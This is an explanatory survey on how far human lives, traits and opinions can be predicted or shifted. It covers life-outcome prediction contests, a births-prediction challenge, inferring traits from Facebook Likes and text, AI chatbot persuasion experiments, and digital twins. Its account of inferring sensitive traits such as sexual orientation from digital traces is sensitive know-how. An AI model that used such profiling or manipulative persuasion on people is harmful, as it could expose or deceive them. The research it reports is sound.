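# Limits on predicting and influencing human minds and societies

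## What would count as a ceiling on predicting or influencing people?

A ceiling on predicting or influencing people is the best result that any predictor or persuader, human or artificial, could reach in a given setting, however capable it is. For prediction, the result is how accurately it could say what people and societies will do, and for influence, how far it could change what people believe and decide. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to work out both ceilings. Poor results so far do not establish a low ceiling, because the methods may be weak.

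Some think a sufficiently capable AI could manipulate people almost without limit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a milder form of this view in 2023, when he predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. Sceptics point out that campaigns and advertisements have little effect on people outside the laboratory, and they expect greater intelligence to increase that effect only a little.

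Four things could limit how well people can be predicted or influenced. Chance may determine part of the outcome. The predictor may lack information, either because nobody collected it or because the decisive event has not happened yet. A prediction may change the behaviour it describes once people hear of it, an effect that social scientists call reflexivity. People also resist influence by checking who is talking to them, arguing back, or leaving.

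### Three abilities that come apart

Modelling one person means predicting what that person will answer, choose or do. Predicting events means forecasting the outcomes of many people's interactions, such as elections, hit songs or wars. Changing beliefs or behaviour means getting people to think or act differently from how they otherwise would have. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, so they may not be a single ability that grows with intelligence.

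A population can be predicted well even when the fates of its individual members cannot. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) recounts how the astronomer Edmond Halley in 1693 used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, to work out how many of the town's roughly 34,000 inhabitants were alive at each age. From this he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so calculate a fair price for a life annuity, which pays its buyer a fixed sum every year until death. Halley's table improved on the English crown's practice of selling annuities at a single price for all ages, but it could not identify which people of a given age would die that year.

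The reverse gap exists too. A good description of every listener, taken singly, leaves out who hears a song first and whom they tell.

An accurate forecast also doesn't necessarily show how to bring the outcome about. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of films. Opening-weekend revenue predicts total revenue very well, and a distributor can use it to adjust the marketing, but it doesn't help anyone make a successful film in the first place. Similarly, a woman may know for certain that her father will refuse to see a doctor but have no idea how to change his mind.

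A message can influence people even when its maker knows almost nothing about them as individuals. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 5,198 people to an unrelated video, a conversation with a chatbot, or a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supports lower, in-state college fees for undocumented immigrants. The researchers instructed the chatbot to listen and adapt its arguments to each person, while the teacher's video was the same for everyone. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35, a difference well within the noise. Chatbots have since improved, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models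 were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Still, the teacher's video worked on viewers he knew nothing about. The researchers had chosen it because it had worked on earlier samples, so they were relying on knowledge of people in general.

### The parts of a prediction error

Most research on prediction scores its results with R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Someone who knows nothing about the individuals can always guess the average, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance of the outcome. R-squared measures the improvement on it:

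R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. A bad model can score below 0 on people who were not in the training data.

To see where the remaining error comes from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, start with everyone who looks identical on the information available. The best possible guess for any member of such a group is the group's true average. A prediction can therefore miss in two ways. The person may differ from the average of the group, or the guess may differ from that average. Over the whole population the two misses add up exactly:

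E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X the information, and f the rule that turns information into a guess. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the error that remains even for the best possible use of the information available. The second is learning error, and statisticians commonly divide it again, into bias and variance. Bias is the miss that persists on average however many fresh samples one trains on, as when somebody fits a straight line to a curved relationship (it enters the sum squared). Variance, in this second sense, is the wobble from sample to sample: train the same method on a different two thousand families and it will give somewhat different predictions. So the standard split has three parts:

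squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

If an outcome has a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 40 of it, even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of 40, so no predictor can have an R-squared above 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. A model with an R-squared of 0.3 has an average squared error of 70. No predictor could remove 40 of that, and the other 30 is learning error, say 20 of squared bias and 10 of variance. The model has removed 30 of the 60 that a predictor could remove, so it is halfway to the ceiling even though its R-squared is far below 1.

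*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's completeness as the reduction in error it achieves over a naive guess, divided by the largest reduction achievable with the same information. In the paper's example of why this measure is needed, 55% accuracy is a striking success for predicting the direction of a stock price from past returns, but dismal for predicting the movement of the Earth from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. In the paper's tests, the standard theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model tried of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was 24% complete.

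The ceiling on how well a given set of features can predict an outcome is hard to measure. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it by predicting the average outcome for each combination of features in a large data set and measuring the error that remains. This needs many observations of every combination, which are available from laboratory experiments on gambles but not in most of life. Lundberg and colleagues studied the prediction of school grades at 15 from data collected up to the age of nine, with 12,942 features and 2,121 children to learn from. Even if every feature were a yes or a no, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. The ceiling can't be measured this way in such a case, so estimates of it have to rest on argument.

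### A ceiling for whom?

Prediction error is irreducible only relative to a given body of information. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the best algorithm had gone wrong. It predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for Charles, who reported 1.75. (The names are pseudonyms.) He was attending an online school, and in that one term he worked from the basement, where he often played video games. No questionnaire at age nine could have recorded this. Hennessey's predicted average was 2.71 and her actual one was 1.25. When the survey asked about her mother at age nine, she ticked "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes called the police. The equation counts both errors as irreducible because it takes the recorded answers as given, but a more detailed question at age nine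 might have captured some of what Hennessey described.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) separates aleatoric error, which comes from inherent randomness, from epistemic error, which comes from lack of knowledge, and argues that much of what researchers label irreducible is epistemic. It cites the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could analyse them all, and wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for it. A ceiling on prediction from survey data therefore does not apply to a predictor that also has access to messages, medical records and the day's events. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close present methods are to the true limit. Martin and colleagues had earlier made a bolder claim. They modelled how posts spread on Twitter, simulated the same process with perfect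 knowledge of the system, and judged that realistic limits are not far above what their best model achieved, which was to explain less than half the variance. Their simulation gives that judgement some support, since even small gaps in the simulated knowledge lowered the limit sharply, but it covers only one kind of event.

The decomposition also identifies fairly exactly which errors extra intelligence can reduce. A better learner working on the same data can shrink bias and variance, but not irreducible error. To lower that, it needs different information or an easier question. Yan and Rahal note that whether somebody will have a child is easier to predict than when, and that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later. A very capable system would presumably look for better information, so the practical question is what it could find out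 in time.

All of this assumes that making a prediction does not change the outcome. Yan and Rahal state their version for a statistical pattern that does not shift, but a public forecast can shift it. Drivers who hear of a coming traffic jam take another road, and depositors who hear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, which may cause the failure. Secret and published predictions can therefore have different ceilings even when they use the same information.

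Two habits of measurement cause a good deal of confusion. One is to report how well predictions match averages. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model whose predicted and actual averages agreed almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.98, although for individual cascades of reposts the figure was 0.34. The other is to report accuracy without asking what a trivial method would have scored. Skill, a notion from weather forecasting, corrects for this. Forecasters there compare an elaborate model with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, or like the historical average for the date. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, define it as a subtraction:

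skill = R² of the complex method − R² of the simple benchmark

Across the 484 outcomes tested, the median R-squared was 0.03 and the median skill was 0.01. Skill depends heavily on the benchmark. The best procedure predicted teenagers' height with an R-squared of 0.62, a skill of 0.29 over a rule that used only the child's sex. Adding height at age nine to that rule raised its R-squared to 0.62 too, so the procedure no longer had any skill over it.

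### Measuring influence

Studies of influence compare people who received a message with a control group who did not, and report the difference in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). A percentage-point effect can be a difference in the average score on a 0 to 100 scale or in the share of people who hold a view. These two measures are not interchangeable, since a person who goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" raises the average without changing the share. The SD, the usual measure of how widely people differ on something, lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

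*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling participants that a chatbot was trying to persuade them cut its effect by 6.8 points, or 0.25 standard deviations (SD), relative to the control condition. One SD was therefore about 27 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 SD moves the average person to what was the 60th percentile, or the 40th if the shift is downward. A shift that size would swing a close referendum but is nowhere near control over any one voter.

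Most such figures come from survey experiments, in which recruited people agree to read or talk and then report their views. Field experiments take place where the behaviour normally occurs, and their effects are often much smaller. Chen and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Their participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. When the researchers advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms with a one-dollar reward, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 conversations reached two messages from the user. Effects also shrank over time. In the 2025 study, the video and the chatbot each raised support for the fees policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. Survey experiments also rely mainly on what people say rather than what they do,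 according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026).

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect measured in a survey would carry over to real YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce a 13-point effect to less than 2 points. The guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, so the experts hardly agreed on even the order of magnitude.

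The discount may not always apply, either. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist of persuasion at Northwestern University, pointed out in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that influence in ordinary use may be implicit. For example, someone asks about dinner, and the chatbot mentions that the dish is a politician's favourite. An experiment that tests one overt argument would not measure that kind of influence.

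### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A ceiling on influence also depends on which methods count. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. Coercion uses "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

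El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both rational and manipulative influence. Other writers reserve it for the rational kind, and this narrower sense is more useful for thinking about limits. In that sense, persuasion changes beliefs or choices by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. A persuader who gives only honest reasons is limited by the strength of those reasons, while a manipulator is limited by which weaknesses the target has and how alert the target is to them. Coercion perhaps has the highest ceiling for influencing behaviour, since most people will hand over a wallet at gunpoint, but it does little to change what they believe.

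El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Experiments face the same problem, because measuring a shift in opinion does not show which part of the message caused it.

Researchers can at least vary what a chatbot conceals. When Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, its effect differed by 0.00 scale points. Disclosing the intention to persuade mattered more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, participants who knew the chatbot was there to persuade them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they wrote slightly more messages and spent more time talking than the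 control group.

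## How well can the course of a person's life be predicted?

The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest in which researchers tried to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which recruited extra unmarried mothers. Staff surveyed families at the birth and again when the child was about one, three, five, nine and 15, asking about money, health, school, housing and relationships. Contestants received the data up to age nine and had to predict six things at 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had joined a job-training programme.

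All contestants worked with the same data on 4,242 families, and the organisers withheld the outcomes they would use for scoring. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), contestants received the outcomes at age 15 for 2,121 families to train their models. The organisers used another 530 families to give instant feedback on submissions and kept the outcomes for the remaining 1,591 hidden until the end.

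Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, reported that 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes and that even the best predictions were not very accurate. For grades, the top R-squared was 0.19. That means the squared error was 81% of what it would be if the model always guessed the average, and the typical error was only about 10% smaller. The best predictions, drawn from nearly 13,000 variables, were only slightly more accurate than those of an ordinary regression on four variables that a specialist had picked by hand.

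*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R-squared is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes with very different rates. In the training data, 21% of caregivers had been laid off, 23% had done job training and only 6% of families had faced eviction. A model with a low R-squared on a rare event can still be useful. Suppose a model could pick out a tenth of families with a 24% risk of eviction, while the rest had a 4% risk. A housing charity would find that very useful, though the R-squared would be only about 0.06.

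Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so different teams tended to make large errors on the same families. This may mean that some lives are inherently hard to predict, but Freiesleben and Zezulka argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that low scores in a contest justify this conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as too few cases or important facts that nobody recorded. Later studies have partly tested both of these explanations.

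### Hundreds of outcomes from the same survey

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. To check, Cantrell and colleagues went through everything the study recorded at age 15. They started with 1,616 variables, added composite scales and two outcomes from the Challenge, and removed those that made poor targets, such as questions that only some families had to answer. For each of the 484 that remained, they trained up to 15,160 models, combining 17 types of model with various ways of scaling and selecting the data. The best of thousands of models will look better than it really is on the data used to choose it, so they tested the best model for each outcome on other families.

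Accuracy varied around the median R-squared of 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning procedure did no better than guessing the average. Along with height, the best-predicted outcomes were whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63), the child's body mass index (0.59) and skin colour (0.58), and household income (0.53). Most of these change slowly or follow closely from what could already be observed when the child was nine.

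The benchmark for skill here was a regression on the single variable most strongly related to the outcome, which is simpler than the benchmark in the Challenge. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R-squared was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. For 31% of all outcomes, the one-variable regression did better than the elaborate procedure.

Some kinds of outcome were easier to predict than others, though none of the patterns is strong. Outcomes about parents had a median R-squared of 0.11, against 0.02 for those about the teenagers, perhaps because adult lives are more settled. Composite scales were easier to predict than single questions (0.06 against 0.02), which fits the idea that quirks in individual answers cancel out when averaged.

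The median of 0.03 does not measure how predictable life is in general. The outcomes include whatever the survey happened to cover, even the interviewer's impression of whether the home was dark inside, and outcomes of that kind had data from 500 families or fewer. Cantrell and colleagues have also used only half of their sample so far, and plan to rerun the whole procedure with the other half once reviewers have commented. They used standard methods, not newer ones such as TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from many kinds of table. A researcher working on one outcome might also do better than their automatic procedure, although it roughly matched the Challenge's winners on the outcomes both predicted. In one respect their task was too easy, because the training and test families came from the same cohort. A model in real use has to predict for a later period, when old patterns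 may no longer hold.

### Who will have a child?

Two thousand families is a small training set for a problem with thousands of variables. The Netherlands offers a much larger one because its government keeps linked records on the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the PreFer data challenge, in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Births suit such a test because they are reliably recorded and easy to define.

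The contest had two parts. In one, teams used a household survey with more than 30,000 variables, but had only 987 people with known outcomes to train on and 395 people to test on. In the other, a smaller group of teams used the population registers, which cover income, jobs, education, housing, family, neighbours and colleagues. These teams had about four million people for training and over a million for testing.

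Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, would have been a misleading score. Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years, so somebody who predicted that nobody would have one would be 85% accurate. The best register model was 87% accurate. The organisers used the F1 score instead, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

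F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the survey's test group, about 88 people had a child. The best model predicted that about 64 people would have a child; 58 of them did, and the model missed the other 30 parents. Its precision was therefore 0.91 (58 of 64), its recall 0.66 (58 of 88) and its F1 0.76.

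| Prediction method | Data | F1 | Precision | Recall | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | registers | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Basic demographic facts | survey | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Stated intentions alone | survey | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Best model | registers | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Best model | survey | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The demographic rows use age, sex, education, partnership status and the age of any youngest child. The intentions row uses only people's answers about whether they expected more children and how soon. Predictions from these answers alone beat 62% of the models submitted for the survey. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model without the questions about intentions, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

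Part of the survey model's lead over the register model is an artefact of incomplete answers. A partial set of answers could confirm that somebody had a child but not that they hadn't, so people who had a child were over-represented, at 22% of the test group, and F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes. After the researchers corrected for this in both training and testing, the survey model scored 0.63, slightly above the register model's 0.59. Still, survey data on about a thousand people, including their answers about their own plans, predicted who would have a child at least as well as administrative records on four million.

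### A ceiling from the biology of conception

Births are also a useful test case because medical researchers have measured how much conceiving and carrying a child depends on chance. Sivak and colleagues could therefore use simulations to estimate a ceiling on how well births can be predicted.

1. They took 1,231 women from the survey whose age, partnership status and intentions they knew, and sampled from them repeatedly to build an artificial population. It had 1,382 members to match the survey and 500,000 to stand in for the registers.
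2. They gave each member a monthly chance of conceiving and an age of sterility, both drawn at random from published distributions. Members who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried every month, and chance decided when, or whether, they conceived.
3. Chance also decided whether each pregnancy ended in a live birth, with odds that depended only on age.
4. Members without a partner had no children. Members who had a partner but didn't want a child had none either, except for births from contraceptive failure, which the researchers handed out at random.
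5. They fitted a simple regression to part of this population, using age, partnership status and intentions, and scored it on the rest.

In the simulated world, only those three facts and chance affect who has a child. The regression uses all three facts, so its remaining errors are due to chance.

How well births can be predicted depends heavily on how many result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of those follow from using no contraception or using it wrongly, and a good predictor might foresee some of them. If contraceptive failures account for only 1% of births, the highest achievable F1 score is 0.94 with the survey data and 0.96 with the register data. If they account for the full 17%, it falls to 0.86 and 0.88. Nearly all of the drop is in recall, because the simulation treats these births as impossible to foresee.

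The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score, and simulated chance accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that. For the registers, the shortfall was 0.41, and chance accounts for 0.04 to 0.12 of it. The rest comes from a mixture of missing information, imperfect methods and luck that the simulation left out. The survey figures are also rough because the test group had only 395 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.83 for the best model and 0.81 to 0.92 for the lower ceiling, so it's just possible that the model was already close to the ceiling.

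The real ceiling for anyone with this information is probably lower than the simulated one. Unlike the simulated couples, real couples sometimes change their minds, separate, or put off trying for a year. Losing a job or falling ill can also change people's plans, and nobody knows how to quantify that effect. However, the simulation treats all differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, when genes and health explain some of them, and a predictor with medical records could use that information. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think much of the remaining chance is irreducible in practice, because removing it would require data on individual cycles and on events inside cells.

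### Where the errors come from

No comparable biology exists for school grades. The best evidence on why the Challenge's predictions of grades failed comes from family interviews by Lundberg and colleagues, who deliberately chose many families whose child had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. The lead interviewers knew neither the grades nor the predictions, so they were less tempted to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

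Charles's grades collapsed in the term he spent in the basement, which came after the last data were collected. Bella's case was more serious. Her parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs, and her mother remembered an ordinary, happy childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella started getting into fights, struggled in class and eventually dropped out. No question the survey could have asked when she was nine would have revealed this.

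In other cases the decisive facts existed early enough to be recorded, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's predicted grade average was 3.04, and her actual average was 3.75. When she was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents let her use their address to enrol at a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The survey had no good measure of this kind of support network. In a third kind of case, such as Hennessey's, the survey had asked about the decisive facts, but not in enough detail.

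Stories like these are perhaps too persuasive. Almost any outcome seems explainable once it is known, and many children who lose a father stay in school. The interviews show the kinds of thing the data lacked, but not how much each would have improved the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. What mattered differed from family to family. One boy's landlord built a gym for him in the basement, and another boy had a wealthy couple from a different state as mentors.

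### Would more data or better models close the gap?

More data can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces only learning error, while adding facts reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, because the model has more possible patterns to sort through. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 1,000 variables and allows any two of them to interact, which would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children.

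Sample size is almost no longer a limit in the Dutch registers. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of increasing size and found only marginal gains beyond about 100,000 people, with roughly four million available. Adding more people of the same kind, described by the same variables, would therefore probably not help that model much. The survey model levelled off at around 1,000 people, but its curve stops at 1,688, so little can be inferred from it about a survey of a million people.

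Better algorithms have been partly tested. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) described a system called life2vec, which had raised hopes for a new approach. It treats each recorded event in a person's life, such as a new job or a move, as a word in a text, and trains a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) on millions of such texts. Its best-known task was predicting early death from Danish registers. As with births, accuracy figures for this task need care because they depend on how common the outcome is in the test group. Predicting that everybody will live is right 50% of the time in a group where half the people died, but far more than 90% of the time among working-age people in general.

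One PreFer team applied the life2vec approach to the Dutch registers, training a transformer on about 19 million life sequences that included events in the lives of parents and partners. It reached an F1 of 0.57. The winning entry, a set of decision trees that used about 100 hand-picked variables, scored 0.59. Another team turned the records into short biographies and trained Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on them. This model also scored 0.57, but each biography included a decision-tree model's prediction, and the team attributed most of the performance to that prediction.

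These results date from 2024 and come from small models run under tight limits on computing time, so they don't show how well the strongest language models of 2026 would predict from the same records. Those models might reduce learning error, though not irreducible error, because they can use what they learned about people in training, while older methods have to learn every pattern from the data.

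Of the people in the register test group who had a child, 21% were missed by all five top models. If the errors had come from weaknesses peculiar to each method, the models should have missed different people, and combining them should have helped. The researchers tried averaging the predictions, feeding them into a further model and pooling the variables, but none of these raised the score. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information. The evidence is limited, however, because four of the five models relied at least partly on the same prepared file of 108 variables and so may have shared a weakness.

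Sivak and colleagues raised the survey model's F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 by giving it the register model's prediction for each person. Part of the gain came from register variables that the survey lacked. The rest came from the size of the register model's training set, but only at the full four million people; versions trained on up to 500,000 added nothing. The 0.05 gain was measured on 395 people, so it may be partly due to chance. The organisers had withheld data on prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs as too sensitive, and nobody had genetic data or records of what couples said to each other.

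The best register model's recall also declined over the three years. It was highest for births at the start of 2021 and fell most steeply in the first months. Most people who gave birth before the autumn of 2021 were already pregnant when the data ended, or about to be. Many of those who had children in 2023 had been through two years of events that records from 2020 could not include.

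## How closely can one person's traits, answers and choices be modelled?

Predictions of a person's current traits and answers should come closer to their maximum possible accuracy than predictions of life events. If records that end in 2020 are used to predict whether someone will have a child in 2023, unexpected events over those three years can change the outcome. There is almost no time for such events when predicting what someone is like today or how they would answer a question today, and what people click, write and buy provides evidence of their traits and opinions.

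### Personality from Facebook Likes

An early large test used Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, a band or a slogan. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers, most of whom had taken a personality test through a Facebook app. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions, and used regression to predict each trait from those dimensions. Few Likes were strong evidence of a trait on their own, and the model worked by combining many weak signals. Fewer than 5% of the users recorded as gay had liked an openly gay page, and liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

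For yes-or-no traits, Kosinski and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC). For political party, this is the probability that the model ranks a random Democrat and a random Republican in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.95 for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 0.88 for gay from heterosexual men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.60 for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user was 21.

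An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one man from each group, the model can tell which is which 88% of the time. This is easier than judging one man alone, because the pair always includes one member of each group. The AUC also ignores how common each group is, so the model would not necessarily be right about 88% of men. The AUC for telling Christians from Muslims was 0.82, but 90% of those users were Christian, so always guessing "Christian" would have been right 90% of the time.

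*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a disputed study by Kosinski and Wang that used photographs of faces, gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.91 applied to 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, nearly seven times the number expected among 100 men chosen at random. The other 53 are not gay, and the list misses 23 of the 70 men who are. A government that persecutes gay men could do terrible harm with such a list, even though it is poor evidence about any one man on it.

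For traits on a scale, such as age or personality, researchers usually report accuracy as the correlation, r, which is 0 when predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. Squaring it gives the R-squared of the best straight-line prediction. Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.75 for age, 0.17 for satisfaction with life, and 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion, two of the "Big Five" personality traits. The correlation for openness is equivalent to an R-squared of 0.18, about what the best entry in the Fragile Families Challenge achieved for school grades.

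The model's accuracy for openness was close to that of a standard personality test, as the paper's abstract said, but mainly because the test was imprecise. It had only 20 questions for five traits, and people who took it twice had openness scores that correlated at only 0.50. On the standard theory of measurement, this means half the variation in each score is noise, so even predictions based on exact knowledge of people's lasting levels of openness would correlate at only √0.50, or 0.71, with scores from a single test. The model's correlation was about 60% of that maximum.

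In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared a computer's judgements, based on Facebook Likes, with those of people who knew the volunteers. The computer's judgements correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores on a 100-question test, and those of a Facebook friend at 0.49. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reported that the computer needed ten Likes to judge more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse, and that the average user then had about 227.

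The comparison favoured the computer, because the friends answered only ten questions about the person, while the researchers had trained the model on thousands of self-ratings, the same measure it had to match. But the model's judgements reflected more than how people fill in forms, since they predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores did. Still, the R-squared was 0.31 for the computer and 0.24 for the friend, so both left most of the variation unexplained. The computer's correlation of 0.56 is also at the high end. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* put the average correlation between digital traces and the five traits at 0.29 to 0.40. These results don't show whether advertisers can sell more by matching messages to such scores.

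### What language models infer from ordinary text

The Likes model had to learn from thousands of people whose traits were already known, but a language model can guess a stranger's traits from their writing without such training. Personal facts seem easier to infer than temperament. *SPARC* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred personal details from the text of 520 real Reddit profiles, rather than by recalling memorised pages.

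The advertisements a website shows someone carry information about that person. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini model guessed the right age bracket for 41% of people using only the advertisements they had seen, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. Its guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. A language model guessed party preference correctly 32% of the time, and human judges did so 25% of the time. Neither predicted income well.

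Personality is harder to model. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), two OpenAI models guessed people's traits from their Facebook posts, and the guesses correlated at 0.29 on average with the users' own test scores. Newer models did no better with richer material. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional experiences. No correlation with the speakers' own ratings exceeded 0.27, and several were negative. One model's trait scores barely changed across three runs on the same interviews, so its guesses were steady but mostly uninformative. The speakers rated themselves on a test with only two questions per trait, which made the benchmark noisy and lowered the correlation that even a very good judge could reach.

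Models did better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), which had them score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as closely as ratings by people who know them usually do. The study didn't test the models directly against friends or family, as the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes. Some of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results may come from the material and the longer tests, but nobody has run both designs on the same people.

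Training on the task also affects accuracy. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested small models without giving them labelled examples, and none beat the best older systems, which had learned from such examples. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that fine-tuned models agreed better with self-reports than models that had not been fine-tuned. The weak results above come from models that were simply asked, and a system trained on the task would probably score higher.

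### Digital twins

Researchers have gone beyond scoring traits to imitating individuals with digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular real person would. To make one, researchers collect a long interview or survey from the person and put the whole record into the model's input, without changing the model itself. They then ask the model a new question.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a well-known set of digital twins, AI models of individual people. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, producing about 6,500 words per person. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Park and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy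 by the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers. Twins based on interviews scored 0.83 (0.85 in an earlier version of the study), those that also had survey answers scored 0.86, and those with only demographic facts scored 0.74. Scores on economic games, in which people share money or trust each other with it, were lower, at 0.66.

Toubia and colleagues (2025) made a public data set of the same kind, Twin-2K-500, from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and much else. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, its twins had an average accuracy of 71.7%, which was about 87.7% of people's own test-retest consistency, meaning how often they give the same answer when asked again later. Accuracy here gives credit for near misses:

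accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

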